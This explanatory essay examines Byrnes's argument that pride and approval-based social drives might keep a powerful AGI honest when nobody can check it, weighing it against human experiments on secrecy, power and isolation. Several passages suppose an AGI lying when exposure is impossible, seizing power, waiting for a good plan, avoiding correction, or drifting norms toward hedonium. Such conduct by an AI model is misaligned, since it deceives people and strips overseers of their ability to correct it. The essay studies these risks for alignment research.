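Petersen's argument is most convincing for a servant who enjoys the work itself, such as a robot that loves doing laundry and always has laundry to do. An AGI that needs company or craves approval depends on others for its contentment, and they may be busy, asleep or hard to please.

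## Would social instincts stay prosocial in an agent that no one could check?

Ana can never be completely sure of getting away with something, because even on an empty street, someone might be watching from a window. Byrnes worries that people may stay honest largely because of this slim chance of getting caught, and that a superintelligence might not face such a chance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

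The pessimist says that a powerful enough AI would think of lies so safe that the idea of getting caught would make no sense to it. If that idea is what makes lying feel bad, nothing would stop the AI from lying. On this view, Approval Reward produces some cooperation among people of similar power, because they can catch and shame each other, but it can't make a superintelligence be nice to people.

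A toy model makes the argument exact. An agent keeps a norm if

p × shame + pride > gain,

where p is the chance of exposure, shame is how bad exposure would feel, pride is how bad it would feel to break the norm even in secret, and gain is what the agent would get by breaking it. With invented values of 20 for shame and 3 for pride:

| Agent and temptation | p | p × shame + pride | Gain | Keeps the norm? |
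|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who could take money from the till | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Clerk with a clever plan for taking it | 0.01 | 3.2 | 4 | No |
| Superintelligence that could tell a convenient lie | 0 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Superintelligence that could seize power | 0 | 3 | 1,000 | No |

Once p, the chance of exposure, is zero, the AGI stays prosocial only if its pride in doing so exceeds what it would gain by misbehaving. Making it more afraid of exposure wouldn't help, because any amount of shame multiplied by zero is zero. Byrnes says that a ruthless AGI with such a fear would wait until it had a really good plan.

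Pride could still restrain the agent if more serious violations reduced it more, as they seem to in people. Suppose the agent loses 2 points of pride for each unit of harm it expects to do by breaking a norm. It would then refuse a gain of 1,000 points if it expected to do more than 500 units of harm. But this relies on the agent's own estimate of the harm, and it might not prevent a long series of acts that each seem harmless.

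The optimist replies that pride is a real motive, not a disguised fear of exposure. In a comment on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes says that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. He also thinks gut feelings can outlast the beliefs behind them. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may know that it can't get out and still feel anxious. Similarly, Ana might feel uneasy about keeping a wallet even after convincing herself that nobody saw her take it.

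### When nobody will know

Economists study secret generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, Christoph Engel found that people gave away 28% on average, and that 36% gave nothing.

The stranger usually doesn't learn who made the decision, but the experimenter often does. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) hid the giver's identity from the experimenter too. Most givers got an envelope containing ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and privately chose ten of these items to leave for the stranger. A few envelopes contained only blank slips, so an envelope that came back without money didn't prove that the giver had kept any. About two-thirds of the givers left nothing.

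The other third gave money away when their chance of exposure was close to zero, so they must have had some other motive. It is also unclear how much the extra secrecy mattered. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) found no difference in behavior between games in which the experimenter could link decisions to people and games in which the experimenter couldn't.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested whether people who share money with a stranger care what the stranger thinks. They let people leave a $10 dictator game and take $9 instead, without the stranger ever hearing about the game. About a third took the $9, although they could have stayed, given nothing and kept $10. Almost nobody left in another version, where the stranger would never learn about the game even if they stayed. Many people were evidently willing to pay a dollar to avoid disappointing a stranger they would never meet. This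 fits Approval Reward, but it suggests that keeping the stranger unaware was enough to relieve them.

People can also keep themselves ignorant of how their choices affect others. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), one group chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split. A second group knew that they would get $6 for option A and $5 for option B, but not which option was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but around 44% didn't. When option A was worse for the stranger, fewer than 40% of this group chose the equal split. In a 2023 meta-analysis of such experiments, Vu and colleagues found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when people got the information automatically.

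This is a serious problem for a safeguard that responds to thoughts. Pride can make Ana feel bad when she thinks "I'm taking this person's money", but she can avoid that feeling by not finding out whether she is. An AGI could likewise avoid predicting how a profitable plan would affect people. Engineers might make it check every plan for such effects, but they would also have to stop it from checking carelessly.

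### Pictures of eyes

If the mere thought of an audience improves behaviour, a picture of eyes might improve it too. In 2006, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts tested this in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. Each week the researchers put up a picture of either eyes or flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

Later evidence is mixed. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) did two meta-analyses, each covering more than 20 experiments, and found that pictures of eyes increased neither the average amount people gave nor their likelihood of giving. A 2019 meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, by about 35%. Eyes may remind people that they could get caught without making them more generous, or the studies of antisocial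 behaviour may overestimate the effect.

This doesn't rule out imagined approval. The eyes on a poster belong to a stranger rather than someone Ana admires, and in Byrnes's theory people often imagine an audience without any reminder. But the early result, had it held up, would have been some of the most direct evidence that an imaginary observer can change behaviour, and it now offers him little support.

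People's obedience to rules that nobody enforces is better evidence for an inner motive. Engel (2021), in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, notes that people follow arbitrary and costly rules to an impressive degree even without enforcement. In his own experiment, participants broke the rule more when they learned that more of their peers had broken it. In the toy model, pride would shrink as more peers broke the norm.

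If a few AGIs secretly started to break a rule and the others found out, the rule could collapse without anyone being punished or rewarded. A single superintelligence would have no AGI peers, but it could still compare itself with people, who often break their own rules.

### What power does to people

Power can let people do as they like openly, without relying on secrecy to avoid blame. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had participants act as leaders who set payouts for themselves and their followers. A leader could take more by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from.

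The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders' decisions over time. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

This counts against the hope that engineers could make an AGI honest and then safely give it power. But the leaders' honesty was an ordinary personality trait, whereas Byrnes has in mind an unusually strong pride in being honest. The game also didn't require anyone to lie, and someone proud of telling the truth may see nothing dishonest in openly taking the larger share.

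Power might also make people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had written about having power, 33% drew it facing the right way from their own point of view, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

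The effect may not be real. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated another experiment from the same paper with more than 3,000 participants and didn't find the effect. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found that giving people power made them better at judging what others feel, perhaps because power makes some people feel responsible. These studies don't show that power reliably reduces empathy. They also have limited relevance to an AGI that could read people's feelings well, since it could know what people feel without caring about it.

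### Rulers and their flatterers

Some rulers have had few constraints for decades, far longer than the hour or so that power lasts in a laboratory. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines how economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from accidents or natural causes. The timing of such deaths is close to random, so any consistent change in growth probably comes from the change of leader. The paper found that leaders substantially affected growth in autocracies, especially those with few limits on the ruler, but found no clear effect in democracies.

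This suggests that a ruler's own qualities matter more when nobody can overrule him. Growth sometimes improved under the next autocrat and sometimes got worse, so the evidence doesn't show that power always corrupts. For an AGI, small differences in how engineers set its drives could therefore have very large effects.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold II as an example of how one man behaved under two sets of constraints. As king of the Belgians, Leopold had to work with a parliament, and during his reign Belgium limited child labour and extended the vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament could stop him. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber, and historians think millions died.

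Leopold presumably had the same innate drives as ruler of Belgium and of the Congo, but the constraints on him weren't the only difference between the two. He never visited the Congo, and like many Europeans of his time, he did not regard Africans as equals. In Byrnes's terms, the people who suffered most were outside his moral circle and never present to trigger his person detectors. An AGI might have the same problem if it controlled people it saw only as numbers in a report.

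Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as an example. Lee was prime minister of Singapore for about 30 years and, Byrnes thinks, stayed "pretty sane and humble". One good case is enough to show that power doesn't have to ruin a person. But Lee's critics point out that his government detained opponents without trial, and Byrnes says that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Lee held regular elections and needed the cooperation of ministers, investors and foreign governments, so he still risked exposure.

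According to Byrnes, powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers partly because they can choose their company and flattery feels good. Another reason is that their subordinates are especially eager to please them, so even someone who used to be frank may start to flatter.

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues rated their own strategic judgment more highly and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. An AGI in charge of people's jobs or safety would have many people trying to please it. Even if it never manipulated anyone, it could learn from their praise that whatever it did was admirable.

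### Does pride need an occasional audience?

Suppose an AGI starts out proud of its honesty and then becomes too powerful for anyone to check. Byrnes's pessimist expects the pride to weaken over time, because it ultimately depends on real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. He points out that people can start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power.

The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 prisoners in an isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison in California, and reported in 2003 that most suffered from anxiety, irrational anger and confused thinking. He also describes people in long isolation who are no longer sure who they are, and some who provoke guards partly to get a reaction.

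Byrnes thinks much of a person's sense of self comes from imagining how they look to others, so he finds it plausible that this sense could fade during a long time alone. He sees a similar pattern in a self-described sociopath who says she has no "anchor" and can present herself in almost any way she likes. If other people's opinions hardly affect her, imagining them may not be enough to give her a stable self-image.

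Prison isolation also involves fear, boredom and confinement in a tiny cell, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage comes from losing an audience. And a powerful AGI would probably have plenty of company, so the more relevant risk is that nobody around it could make it face an unwelcome opinion.

A second toy model shows how quickly pride might fade. Suppose that an AGI's pride starts at 3 and loses 5% of its strength in every year without a real chance of exposure. After 30 years it would be

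3 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the loss depended on how much thinking the AGI had done, and the AGI thought 100 times faster than a person, this would take less than four months. The 5% is invented, and the true rate could be zero.

Some gut reactions, such as phobias, can persist for a very long time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses people who still fear harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters. The thought of a spider triggers fear, which the predictor then treats as confirmation, so it may never learn that the spider is harmless. If guilt works the same way, an AGI could keep feeling bad about lying even if nobody ever caught it.

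But therapists can often cure a phobia with careful exposure to the thing a person fears. Similarly, an AGI that told many small lies without consequences might unintentionally lose its sense of guilt. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, found something similar in people. Participants who benefited from misleading a partner about the amount of money in a jar told bigger lies as the experiment went on. Activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, fell with repeated dishonesty, and larger falls predicted larger increases in lying on the next decision. So whether an AGI ever starts to break its norms may matter more than how long it goes unobserved.

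The optimist suggests finding out why people need occasional contact with reality, if they do, and then removing that need from the AGI. Some setting in the brain might control the need. The pessimist doubts this would work because he thinks the need comes from a problem any learning agent would face.

### The updating dilemma

Byrnes calls this problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose that engineers have a source of labels for what is honest and dishonest, such as Hugh's reactions, and use it to train the AGI's gut feelings. They then have to decide whether this training should ever stop:

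| Choice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Keep updating the reactions | The AGI learns to fit the labels, including their mistakes, and new technology creates situations in which the labels no longer match what the engineers meant |
| Stop updating them | The world and the AGI's understanding of it keep changing, so the old reactions no longer mean what they used to |

Byrnes describes what could go wrong if the updates stopped and an AGI were left with a fixed positive reaction to being helpful. Suppose it meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking him out of his faith would be helpful in some ways and not in others. A person in this position would keep thinking about it and checking how it felt until she reached a view. The AGI might instead form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its concept of helpfulness with a better one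 that it had no feelings about, and become indifferent to helping anyone.

In *Perils*, he proposes that human brains partly avoid the dilemma by updating their social reactions only when other people are present. He illustrates this with an imaginary being called Omega, who offers him a series of deals involving distant aliens. On the first day, pressing a button would put a speck of dust in an alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV infection. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know.

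Byrnes would press the first button but not the last. An AGI with a behaviorist reward function might press them all, because each secret misdeed would be rewarded, which would train it to accept the next. Byrnes finds the thought of the aliens' suffering immediately punishing, however far away they are. He suggests that his brain learned this reaction from encounters with people and doesn't unlearn it when no people are around.

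He later decided that he had overestimated the role of the pauses in learning. In *Notes*, he says the aliens are protected by a reward function that responds to his belief about whether they are happy. Pausing updates by itself produces phobias and aversion to risk, not kindness. So engineers can't make an AGI care about people just by pausing its updates at the right moment.

A reader of *Perils* objected that for most of history, people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day without opposing slavery. On Byrnes's account, this daily contact should have kept training the owners' social reactions. The reader thinks much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, and that people absorb it until it feels natural. If so, an AGI would need more than regular contact with the people under its control to stay prosocial, especially if it already had a reason not to care about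 them.

Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether to fix any of an AGI's values, such as its opposition to torture. If engineers don't, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology. If they do, they prevent moral progress and may make the AGI too brittle to cope with those changes. One reader of *Notes* suggested an AGI that predicts where a change to itself would eventually lead, and rejects the change if it would lead to torture. It would be hard to stop the AGI from also protecting arbitrary concepts it started with.

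For both dilemmas, Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI continue to change. He gives two reasons why this might be acceptable:

- People already live this way, since nobody fixes human values permanently.
- An AGI with foresight could deliberately protect what matters to it. People do this when they refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because people's values change while others can still argue with them, vote against them or arrest them, and an unchecked AGI would face none of this. The other reason helps only if the AGI has good values when it starts to protect them. An AGI proud of its honesty might foresee and avoid situations that would tempt it to lie, but one proud of its cunning could use the same foresight to avoid correction.

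Byrnes's truth-seeking AGI would postpone part of the problem, because it would think about new technologies and discuss them with people before anyone used them. But Byrnes admits that thinking hard about philosophy can upset an agent's concepts even if nothing in the outside world changes.

### Slow changes in the norms

An AGI could also follow every norm and still lead people to a terrible outcome by slowly changing the norms themselves. Human norms can change quickly without anyone planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* calls the sudden change of established behaviour "poorly understood", and gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which was quickly becoming unacceptable when the entry was written.

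Whether small steps get past an AGI's pride depends on how it adds them up. Let the distance between today's norms and a world of hedonium be 1, and suppose that a step of size d costs the AGI

100 × d²

in pride. A single jump would cost 100. A hundred steps of 0.01 would cost 0.01 each, or 1 in total. If the AGI expected to gain 50 from hedonium, it would refuse the jump and take the hundred steps. But if a step cost 100 × d, both routes would cost 100 and the AGI would refuse both.

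Byrnes's optimist argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant superintelligence could plan ahead. He is in effect betting that an AGI would take its total drift into account.

The pessimist objects that the optimist is being inconsistent. Pride was supposed to be safe because it wasn't about the future, but now it has to concern the future to prevent drift. The optimist replies that an AGI could care about the story of its whole life, including what sort of influence it has had on the world. Being kind today and leaving people a good future would both be part of that story. The pessimist answers that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will give the future enough weight. The optimist concedes this and claims only that the plan might work.

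The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about whether people are a reassuring example. Most people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that simulates a wonderful life. The pessimist agrees that this is true for now, but suspects that human culture too is drifting, over the long run, towards whatever is most rewarding. The optimist thinks culture changes more or less at random.

Byrnes ends up closer to the optimist on this question, but the argument from foresight has two gaps. The part of the AGI that wants hedonium could also use foresight, to find steps toward it that wouldn't hurt the AGI's pride. And if many AGIs shared power, perhaps none of them would control where their culture was going, just as no person controls where ours is going.

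### Where the human evidence runs out

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some forms of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this "only happens in a certain kind of setup". He means the desire-first route, in which pride develops from something the agent already loves and so would depend less on anyone's praise.

His main example of this kind of pride is his own honesty, which he has never had to maintain while holding unlimited power. He also doesn't know exactly how the desire-first route works, so he can't say which parts would persist if no one were watching.

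Better human examples may not exist. No one has ever observed a person for whom p in the toy model was zero and the gain was the whole world. Even absolute rulers had to sleep, eat food that someone else had prepared and trust their guards. They could lose a war or be overthrown in a coup, and they all grew old. Some of them behaved terribly anyway, and we can't tell whether the better ones behaved well out of pride or because they still needed other people.

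In the comments on *"Act-based approval-directed agents"*, Byrnes grants that the argument from human examples needs "a heavy dose of nuance and caveats". He still thinks it has some force, since at least some people make the situation better and AGIs wouldn't have to resemble the average person. A reader replied that these people may do good partly because they are limited, for example in intelligence. Engineers could give an AGI the same limits, but someone else could copy the design and remove them.

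The experiments also can't show how people would behave if no one could check them. They involve a few dollars, last an hour or two, and take place in a building run by someone else. Most participants probably assume, correctly, that a researcher will study what they do.
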